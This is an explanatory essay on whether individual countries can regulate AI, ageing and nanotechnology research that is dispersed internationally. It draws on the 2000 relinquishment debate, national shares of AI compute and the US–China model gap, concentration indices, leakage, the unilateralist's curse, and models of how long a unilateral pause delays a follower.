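# Can AI and life-extension research be governed by single countries when it is spread across many?

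## The argument that dispersed research cannot be stopped

Research on artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nanotechnology goes on in many countries, so when a government wants to forbid, slow or attach conditions to some of it, a standard objection is that the work will continue elsewhere. This objection depends on dispersion, meaning how widely the capacity to do a kind of research is spread across countries. According to the objection, if dispersion is high enough, a national rule changes little except where the research happens, and the country that adopts the rule may fall behind those that do not.

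Politicians still make this argument. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for developers to slow the pace, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium (a temporary stop to a defined kind of work, imposed or voluntary). According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reported that Johnson had been blunter two days earlier, saying China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate at all. Yet Johnson also told reporters that AI developers needed independent auditors and more transparency, and that he expected the American and Chinese presidents to make commitments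 to each other. So even a firm advocate of the argument applies it only to some rules. Much of the disagreement is about which rules it applies to. The rest is about purpose, since some people want a rule to keep a technology from existing anywhere, while others want only to keep their own country out of it.

### The exchange of 2000

The dispute took its modern form when Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed that humanity give up certain lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was alarmed that an engineered microbe or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply beyond anyone's control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that the new technologies could let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials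 and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large.

Joy rejected two other responses to the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and defensive shields, such as the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. Joy instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, which Joy stressed was unilateral and without preconditions. States later built on that decision in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. According to Joy, the Americans saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so the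 research would have helped arm their enemies.

Joy acknowledged that the model would not transfer easily. Governments had developed the weapons of the 20th century in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, would have to resemble the checks for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would need access to private firms and computer networks, which would reduce privacy and commercial secrecy. Critics could attack this kind of verification because inspectors have very little to find if a small group needs only knowledge, and no large facility or rare material.

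The philosopher Max More answered within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), from the Extropy Institute, a think tank that favoured using technology to overcome human limits. More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that promised medical, material and military benefits. Nuclear weapons technology had spread even though it was terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so More doubted that anyone could hold back every company, government and hidden group. If only responsible countries held back, More argued, they would disarm themselves, so open societies should speed up research and work on defences. More also argued that delay would harm people, because ageing and death amounted to a "serial extinction" that research might end.

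The nuclear comparison proves less than More wanted. Some states obtained the bomb despite controls, so the controls were imperfect. But a government deciding whether controls are worth the trouble needs to know how many more states would have obtained it without them, and the comparison does not show that.

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first unsettled Joy, shared Joy's view of the dangers but thought his remedy too broad. He described nanotechnology as the work of "myriad projects with diverse goals", part of a general trend towards smaller devices, rather than a single centralised effort. He argued that abandoning a whole field would be economic suicide for competing companies and nations. It would also push the work underground and leave the least responsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

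Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, the giving up of narrow and specified things. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, against machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. A replicator would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, and the server's operators could cut it off.

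As More had already recognized, less cautious developers would also refuse the narrow limits of the fine-grained approach. If a broad ban fails because some laboratories will not comply, it is not obvious why a narrow one would succeed. Kurzweil's best answer is probably that a narrow rule places little burden on compliant laboratories, since a safer design may do the same job, so fewer laboratories have a reason to break it. This helps with careless developers but does not stop someone who wants a weapon.

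In 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, declined to sign, partly because those who agreed to a pause "may fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". His main fear had shifted since 2000 from outlaws continuing the forbidden work to competitors continuing it.

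### The argument in numbered steps

Stated as premises, the reasoning that these writers share looks roughly like this:

1. Many sites: groups in many countries are able to do the research.
2. Strong incentives: those groups and their governments expect to gain money, health or military strength from it, and will not stop because one country does.
3. Substitutable sites: if groups in one country stop, groups elsewhere can do the same work about as well and about as soon.
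4. Weak enforcement abroad: the country that stops has no effective means of making the others stop.

Therefore one country's rule will neither stop the research worldwide nor slow it much.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it does not establish that the country should do without the rule. More and Johnson need another premise for that, either that a rule is pointless unless it works worldwide or that falling behind does more harm than the rule does good.

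For AI, the evidence for premise 2 is good. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a company that holds back for a week gives rivals the chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework even allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The mood in China is similar. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quoted Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, as saying "Development is paramount." Still, these incentives do not always prevail. Rodriguez also noted that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, and the Chinese speakers saw room for cooperation with Washington on safety.

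Premise 3 is more open to challenge, though the political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave an example in its favour in *Gene Regime* (2002). Germany restricted genetic research more than many rich countries did, and Fukuyama wrote that most German pharmaceutical and biotech companies had moved their laboratories to Britain, the United States and other less restrictive places. Moving an activity to a country with looser rules is called regulatory arbitrage. One site can replace another in such a case because the firm can take its methods with it.

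Sites can also depend on one another, and then the premise fails. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is true of AI. By the estimates it gathers, the top US laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead, but the measured gap between released models is only about seven months. Copying accounts for much of the difference. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, buy datasets after prices have dropped and adopt methods that the Americans have already proved, so an American slowdown would slow them too. Giving up computing power would also set the leader back less than one might think, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the power that the last one took. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if the trend is even, losing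 half the computing power would set the leader back a little over three months.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. In Joy's account of the biological weapons decision, others would likewise have copied the leader's research, so stopping it at home had an effect abroad. But the AI figures are estimates based on other estimates, and a follower might learn to lead if the leader stopped advancing for long enough.

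Fukuyama replied to the argument that no regulatory regime is leakproof and none needs to be. Murders still happen, he wrote, but nobody concludes that the law against murder is useless. He and Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, debated the issue online in *The clone wars* in March 2002. Stock pointed out that genetic screening of embryos was a crime in Germany and that affluent Germans went to Brussels or London for it, so the ban had merely reserved the technology for people who could travel. Fukuyama answered that whether relocation matters depends on what the rule is for. A ban on cloning people resembles a ban on incest, he argued, and a few rich people who had themselves cloned abroad would not undermine it.

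Fukuyama seems to be right about cloning, because the harm falls on the child and on the society that permits the practice. The murder comparison works for the same reason, since each murder the law prevents is a gain whatever happens in the next country. The comparison does not carry over to Joy's replicators, because one escape anywhere would affect everyone, and a rule that stopped nine laboratories in ten might only postpone it. A delay is useful if people use the time to build defences, but this is a much smaller benefit than a murder law provides. Fukuyama granted that regulation must eventually become global, but held that national rules must come first because states develop rules for themselves before they can agree on them with others.

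### What a rule would have to cover

The premises fit some fields better than others, and none of the fields has clear boundaries. Life-extension research seeks treatments to slow, stop or reverse ageing, rather than to treat one disease. Many scientists in the area call it geroscience and state a more modest aim. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, describes that aim as delaying several age-related diseases by acting on the biology they share, and distinguishes it from the search for indefinite lifespan. *Healthy life extension* reports that the drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice even when treatment starts late, but *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* rates the proof of benefit in people as limited.

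Getting that proof takes large trials. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* describes the design of one that would test the diabetes drug metformin in 3,000 participants over five years. Nobody could run such a trial in secret. Stock thought that a serious ban would drive work out of sight, but this is far more plausible for laboratory research on ageing than for clinical trials.

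The line between treating ageing and treating a disease is hard to draw. In *World-first*, Ledford (2026) reported that Life Biosciences, a Boston company, had treated the first person in a trial that switches on three genes to make old cells behave like young ones. The patients have glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The company's chief scientific officer said it was proceeding "one age-related disease at a time" and hoped to reach whole-body rejuvenation someday. A ban on life-extension research would either fail to cover this trial or forbid a possible treatment for blindness.

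Nanotechnology has an older and a newer meaning, and participants in the 2000 debate switched between them. Joy feared assemblers, the molecule-sized machines that Drexler described in 1986, which would build products by guiding chemical reactions and might copy themselves. Today the word covers almost anything with key features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told the US Congress that contemporary electronics already met this standard, and that the field was advancing "on hundreds of fronts", including particles added to plastics and textiles. This is good evidence that engineered materials are being developed at many sites, but hardly evidence that self-replicating machines are. Kurzweil's defence was that the field moves forward by hundreds of small steps, each harmless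 in itself. If so, a regulator's difficulty is choosing the step at which to stop.

Much of this work is also dual-use, meaning it can serve civilian purposes or cause serious harm. Kurzweil told Congress that the same techniques that might cure a cancer might also help a terrorist engineer a pathogen. Joy thought nuclear technology posed less of a problem because its commercial and military uses could be separated reasonably well and radioactivity made tests detectable. Dual use strengthens premise 2 because it gives every country a peaceful reason to keep its laboratories open. It also makes verification harder.

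AI differs from the other fields in how much computing power it needs. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it data, measuring its errors and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce them. This takes thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for weeks or months. The computing power used to train and run AI systems is called compute. Because the most capable models need so much of it, knowledge alone is not enough to build them, and in that respect AI looks more like Joy's picture of nuclear weapons than his picture of the new technologies. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the chips may be a chokepoint, which is an input that is hard to replace and comes from so few suppliers that controlling them controls the activity.

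A model becomes harder to control after training if the developer publishes its parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify this open-weight model. Joy observed that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and cannot be taken back once released. The same is true of a published model, though not of the process of making one.

### Five points of control

People who say that a country cannot regulate dispersed research are usually thinking of a ban. Governments have other powers, and dispersion weakens some of them much more than others.

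A government's simplest means of control is its own funding, which it can withhold from a line of research or grant with conditions. In the United States, as Fukuyama noted, federally funded experiments on people require the approval of a review board. Such conditions bind only researchers who want the money, and private or foreign funders may replace it.

Joy's critics were thinking of research on the country's own soil. A state can prohibit such research and send inspectors. Premises 3 and 4 bear directly on this power, since a laboratory that moves abroad is no longer subject to the prohibition.

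A country has wider reach when it controls sales in its home market, because foreign producers must meet its rules or lose its customers, wherever their laboratories are. Fukuyama gave a political example, in which the Chinese authorities made Yahoo! and Microsoft's MSN restrict unsympathetic stories on their Chinese-language sites by threatening their right to operate in China. Spreading research across countries does little to weaken this power as long as the market is big enough for firms to want to sell there. But the power cannot be used to control a product that nobody intends to sell there, such as a weapon.

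A government can have some control over foreign research that it cannot inspect by refusing to license exports of the chips, instruments or materials that the research depends on. Premise 4 is false to the extent that laboratories cannot get these inputs elsewhere, and it becomes true again when another supplier appears.

A state can also punish its citizens and firms for what they do abroad. Many states already prosecute their nationals for bribing foreign officials, and they could treat a forbidden experiment or treatment the same way. In Stock's example, the German ban did not stop patients from taking the train to Brussels. To stop them, Germany would have had to prosecute them when they came home, which is much more intrusive than shutting a clinic.

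## Where AI, ageing and nanotechnology research is done

Counting is a partial test of premise 1 of the argument, that groups in many countries are able to do the research. For AI, the result depends on what is counted, because a country can publish a large share of the world's papers but own few of the computers needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time). Ageing and nanotechnology research is harder to count because people disagree about what belongs in either field.

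### Who has the computing power

The most direct estimate comes from tracking AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch, a research organisation, combined customs records with figures for domestic production. Customs records are unusually informative here because most of the world's supply ships from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

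China's share is larger by number of chips, at 18%, but many of those chips are weaker models. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The Taipei Times (2026) cited an annual report on AI that found total computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of the total, so national shares could shift quickly if new chips went to different countries.

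Customs records show where a chip was sent, but its user may be in another country. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The records can also list the wrong country if a smuggler makes a false declaration.

An older method counts whole machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveyed large AI systems and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. This method misses undisclosed machines. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on such systems, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Still, two quite different methods both put about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States, so that estimate is probably roughly right.

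Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% above is a coincidence, since that figure describes where the compute is, not who owns it. Epoch used company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips each supplier had sold, then divided the chips among the known large buyers. It converted everything into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, based on how many simple 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness also depends on the task.

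The method does not show where the chips are, and Epoch AI notes that the big American owners often build data centres abroad. The method also counts rented chips under their owners rather than their users, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the leading developers but own very little of the hardware they use, barely appear.

By the same method, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the four largest American owners. This is half the customs figure, probably in part because it leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world's stock.

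A country's share of AI computing power indicates its chances of keeping up with the leaders, but is a poor guide to whether it can build what they built three years ago. A small share of a very large stock can still be a lot. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, so China's 5% comes to about a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that a laboratory with that much could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. No single Chinese company has all of China's share, however, and much of it is used to serve customers.

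Five leading AI developers together use somewhat under a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Companies use much of the rest to select advertisements and videos or to serve cloud customers. They could use some of it to train frontier models instead, so more companies could become frontier developers than the current number suggests.

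### How far behind the others are

A government that worries about being overtaken will care more about the quality of AI models than about the computing power used to build them, and the gap between countries in model quality is much narrower.

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. It combined many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it then calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

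The data behind this average run to December 2025. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, though critics disputed its method. In October, *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the gap was about 6.5 months in autumn 2026.

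These figures are too close for the trend between them to mean much, since changing the tests can easily move a result by a month or two. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch cites evidence that such models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. Evaluations that rely on private tests therefore tend to find a longer lag.

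Chinese models almost match American ones when ordinary users judge them. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Heffernan reports the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage has no real meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Most people's questions are too easy to separate two very good models. The difference shows on hard tasks. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, was well below the newest American ones in cyber capabilities.

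Epoch AI separately found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models. The gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month estimate uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of comparisons based on random resamples of the test results. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. They warn that even six months may be too short, because companies sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased.

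The studies behind the four-month and seven-month figures used different rules and covered different years, so the figures don't show that open models are three months ahead of Chinese ones. The two groups also overlap, since most of the best open models were Chinese by 2026.

In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored within one point of Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released that July. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took more than 100 times as much compute to train, though it marks the figure for Grok 4 as speculative. Part of the difference came from better methods and part, no doubt, from the copying that ChinaTalk described. A follower can evidently reach a given level with a small fraction of the compute the pioneer used, so capability spreads more widely than chips do, after a delay of some months.

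### Papers, patents and sovereign projects

China leads the world in AI papers and citations, according to Heffernan, and holds around 74% of granted AI patents. American laboratories employ many researchers who grew up and studied abroad, especially in China and India.

Governments outside the United States also support AI computing projects to serve national interests. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and Epoch reports that they made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025. They put chips in more countries, but the buyers all depend on the same American supplier, and companies rather than states seem to own most of the projects.

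It is often unclear which country an activity belongs to. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 47 countries and territories across 137 elements of the AI supply chain, from materials to finished services. It records where each company has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips for others. Liu and Turobov add that hosting either the headquarters or the work is not enough by itself to give a government control.

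Google DeepMind is a similar case, with its headquarters in London and its owner in California. Epoch credits DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro to both the United States and the United Kingdom in the data for the Chinese comparison, but to the United States alone in the later data for the open-weight comparison.

### An effective number of countries

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to study monopolies, can also measure how concentrated research is among countries. It is the sum of the squares of each country's share. If one country does all the research, the index is 1. If ten countries each do a tenth, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The inverse of the index is the effective number of countries, meaning how many countries with equal shares would give the same concentration. In the second example, it is ten.

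For AI compute, squaring the shares of 0.72 and 0.10 gives 0.518 and 0.010, so the index is about 0.53 and the effective number of countries is 1.9. This leaves out the 18% that went to the rest of the world, but small shares add little to the index when squared. Even if one country held all of that 18%, the effective number would only fall to 1.8.

The distribution of research looks very different in biology. Vakili and colleagues (2015) tabulated by country the papers published between 1999 and 2010 on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. The same calculation for these papers gives an index of about 0.14, roughly what seven countries with equal shares would produce. No country can have produced as much as 40% of the papers, because the square of that share, 0.16, would alone exceed the index.

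| What is counted | Largest shares | Index | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied, 2022 to mid-2026 (Epoch AI) | US 72%, China 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| AI compute supplied, first half of 2026 (Banyan Hill) | US 78% | at least 0.61 | at most 1.6 |
| Performance of large AI systems, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | US 75%, China 15% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Granted AI patents (Heffernan) | China about 74% | at least 0.55 | at most 1.8 |
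| Embryonic stem cell papers, 1999 to 2010 (Vakili and colleagues) | none as high as 40% | 0.14 | 7 |

Concentration gives a government power over a field only when the concentrated thing is a chokepoint, so the index should be read with caution. AI patents are about as concentrated as AI compute, but in China rather than the United States, and China could not halt AI research by closing its patent office. A patent records a claim to an invention. Applicants also tend to file first at home, so a country that encourages patenting will have many patents.

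AI research can be dispersed even though frontier AI is not. A mathematician in Lagos or Warsaw can invent and publish a better training method, and a student can modify an open-weight model on rented hardware, but neither has the chips to train a frontier model. So premise 1 is true of AI research in general and of reproducing frontier results from a year or so earlier, but much less true of training at the frontier.

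### Ageing research

Ageing research has no input that can be tracked like shipments of AI chips, so it is usually measured by papers, trials and budgets. All of these measures depend on how the field is defined. The US National Institute on Aging is the largest public funder, but most of its money goes to Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The field is large and clearly centred in the United States if it includes that work, but small if it includes only attempts to slow ageing itself.

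The histories of two treatments are perhaps more informative. Researchers in Montreal isolated the drug rapamycin from soil collected on Easter Island. The best-known evidence that it lengthens the lives of mice came from an American programme that repeats each experiment at three sites. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto identified four genes that can return adult cells to an embryonic-like state. Laboratories in California and Boston later used such genes on living mice, and Life Biosciences took three of the four into a glaucoma trial in patients. No country controlled an indispensable step in either case. Testing whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes a colony of animals, a supply of the drug and about three years, so any good university could do it.

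Money is less evenly spread. Altos Labs, a cell rejuvenation company, started in 2022 with $3 billion and institutes in California and in Cambridge, England. Saudi Arabia set up the Hevolution Foundation to pay for ageing research in other countries. Large trials are the scarcest of all. The planners of the 3,000-person metformin trial spent years looking for funds because the drug is old and cheap, and no company stood to profit if the trial succeeded.

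Drug development in general is becoming more dispersed because of China. China had few original drugs in 2010 and now has the second-largest number in development, after the United States, and Western companies regularly buy the rights to Chinese compounds. Going from one dominant country to two is a modest change by the Herfindahl index, but it matters more for premise 3, the claim that work stopped in one place will continue in another, because China can now take a drug from the laboratory through human trials without any American company.

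### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology was international from the start. In 1981, two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich built the scanning tunnelling microscope, which made single atoms visible. A British and American team working in Texas discovered fullerenes, which are ball-shaped carbon molecules. Sumio Iijima described carbon nanotubes in Japan, and Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in Manchester. China now publishes more nanotechnology papers than any other country. Patent counts are again less helpful, because American applicants are prominent at the American patent office and Chinese applicants at the Chinese one.

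The nanotechnology figures above cover materials, many of which can be made with modest equipment. But the advanced chips that AI runs on are also nanotechnology in the modern sense. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips. TSMC relies on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

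The effective number of countries for nanotechnology is large when measured by papers on nanoparticles, but very close to one when measured by the manufacture of leading AI chips. It cannot be calculated for self-copying assemblers, the machines Joy feared most, because nobody has built one yet.

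## How the spread of research weakens one country's rules

How much the spread of research weakens a national rule depends on what the rule is for, as Fukuyama argued about cloning. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, offered a way to sort these aims. A public good is a benefit that everyone can enjoy, whoever pays for it. Economists had assumed that its amount was the sum of people's contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also be the smallest single contribution (a weakest-link good, like the strength of a chain) or the largest (a best-shot good). Barrett applied this scheme to countries in *Why cooperate?*. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, whereas eradicating polio takes every country, and protecting the ozone layer depends on the total effort of most, as Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of Barrett's work explains.

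How much one country's restraint achieves depends on its aim. National action is enough to protect local patients as long as they don't go abroad for treatment, because their protection is not a global good. Reducing the total amount of risky work is a total-effort good. If every laboratory that handles a dangerous virus adds a similar small chance of an accident, closing some of them reduces the risk in proportion. Preventing even one release of a self-spreading organism, or of a method that anyone can copy, is a weakest-link good, because the outcome depends on the least careful participant.

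Hirshleifer was hopeful about weakest-link goods because people have less reason to shirk when any shortfall lowers the total for everyone, including themselves. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed both predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

The hopeful conclusion probably does not apply to research, because it assumes that the participants want the public good in question, and a scientist who expects a cure does not want the work to stop. Anomaly criticised Barrett on similar grounds for treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when it was unclear how many people even had an opinion about them.

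### Leakage

For a total-effort aim, the main quantity is leakage, the share of restricted activity that reappears in other countries:

leakage = rise abroad caused by the rule ÷ fall at home

Suppose a ban ends 40 projects at home and causes 28 to start abroad. Leakage, the number of projects started abroad as a share of those ended at home, is 28/40, or 70%, and the world has 12 fewer projects rather than 40 fewer. If leakage exceeded 100%, the ban would increase the total number of projects.

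It is hard to tell how many foreign projects the rule caused, because their number may have been growing anyway. An estimate has to compare that number with what it would have been without the ban. Projects also differ in danger. If each of the 28 is 43% more dangerous than the projects it replaced, perhaps because supervision is looser, the whole benefit disappears, since 28 × 1.43 is about 40.

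Leakage can also be negative. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal AI companies that each devote half of their compute to making models more capable. When one company cuts this share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35%. A cut of about 50 percentage points at one company thus leads to a combined cut of 30 points at the others, which is leakage of −60%. Yet the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%, whereas the same limit on all three companies would reduce it to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, the example shows that a rule can have negative leakage and leave most of the danger in place if the remaining sites are enough to cause the harm.

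When one competitor slows down, the others may slow down or speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize for winning, divided by what each surviving company keeps in any case, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of competitors. This threshold is 0 for two competitors, 3 for three and 8 for four. So as more competitors enter a field, restraint by one becomes less likely to slow the others and more likely to make them speed up.

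### The unilateralist's curse

One country's rule can fail even if nobody abroad is greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined 20 countries that all want what is best for the world and can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but one concludes the opposite and releases them. The most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone, and the more estimates there are, the further the most optimistic one is likely to be from the truth.

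If each of n independent actors has a chance p of going ahead with something harmful, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, the risk is 10% for two actors and 64% for 20. If one country's ban removes one actor, the risk falls from 10% to 5% when there were two actors, but only from 64% to 62% when there were 20.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how likely errors of judgement are to make an actor go ahead with a harmful action. If the action's true value is −1 and each actor's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, each has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. They propose that each actor be more cautious than its own estimate suggests, or defer to a vote or an institution. Within a country, the law often does this by giving one body the decision.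 The problem returns between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the work is the most likely to allow it.

The same arithmetic applies to an agreement that needs every country's consent. If each of 20 countries independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The spread of research therefore makes the work harder to stop and also makes it harder to get every country to agree to stop it.

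Assuming that countries decide independently can overstate or understate the risk. Regulators read the same studies and copy each other's conclusions, so their errors overlap. If the 20 countries formed four blocs that each decided as one, the risk would be 19% rather than 64%. But a government may go ahead only because it expects others to, in which case p, the chance that each country goes ahead, rises with the number of countries. Countries are also unlikely to be equally cautious. If one of the 20 has a 50% chance of going ahead, the total risk rises to 81%, and a ban in any one of the others barely reduces it.

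Countries also negotiate, and Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought it very unlikely that a single city would cool the planet over the rest of the world's objections. In drug development, too, a chemist would have little reason to abandon a promising molecule over a possible side effect, because later trials exist to find such problems. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare extreme harms, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI combined all of these.

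A more basic objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that following their advice might not have improved history. They cited Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answered that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies suppressed dissent so strongly that some excess of independence did good. Spreading beneficial research across countries protects it, because 20 regulators are unlikely to all forbid it by mistake.

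### How long a one-country stop lasts

A leading country can delay a result even if it cannot prevent it. In the simplest case, a follower is six months behind and works as fast as the leader. If the leader stops, everything it would have discovered arrives six months late. The delay equals the follower's lag, which for Chinese AI models has averaged about seven months.

It is longer if the follower has been learning from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumed that the follower's speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the two, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to learn, so the follower slows down as it approaches. It draws level after

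T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Gan took T to be 12 months, twice the six-month lag, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project rather than a measurement. From this, Gan calculated that about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning. With the same T, that share would be 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight.

Once the follower catches up, it has nobody to copy. In this example, its own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's former pace. A result that the leader was a month from reaching would therefore take the follower about 17 months, with 12 to catch up and about five to do the remaining research. That is a delay of about 16 months. The delay is longer for results that were further off, as long as the follower's own research does not improve.

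But the follower's own research may well grow, because a ban gives researchers and investors a reason to move there. By the same formula, a 10% increase in that research shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months, and doubling it cuts the time from 12 months to about eight. Researchers who move may also bring unpublished methods, which would close part of the gap at once.

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. The follower then gets closer but never overtakes. In Gan's full simulation, where research speeds up as AI improves, the leader can keep its lead using less than 1% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

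In the simulation, a pause by the leading country alone lowers the risk almost as much as a joint pause. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and 27% if both pause for that long. However, these figures assume that the first country to finish developing the AI removes the danger from both countries' programmes. If each programme stays dangerous until its own development is finished, the risk is still 79% even with a joint pause of 24 months.

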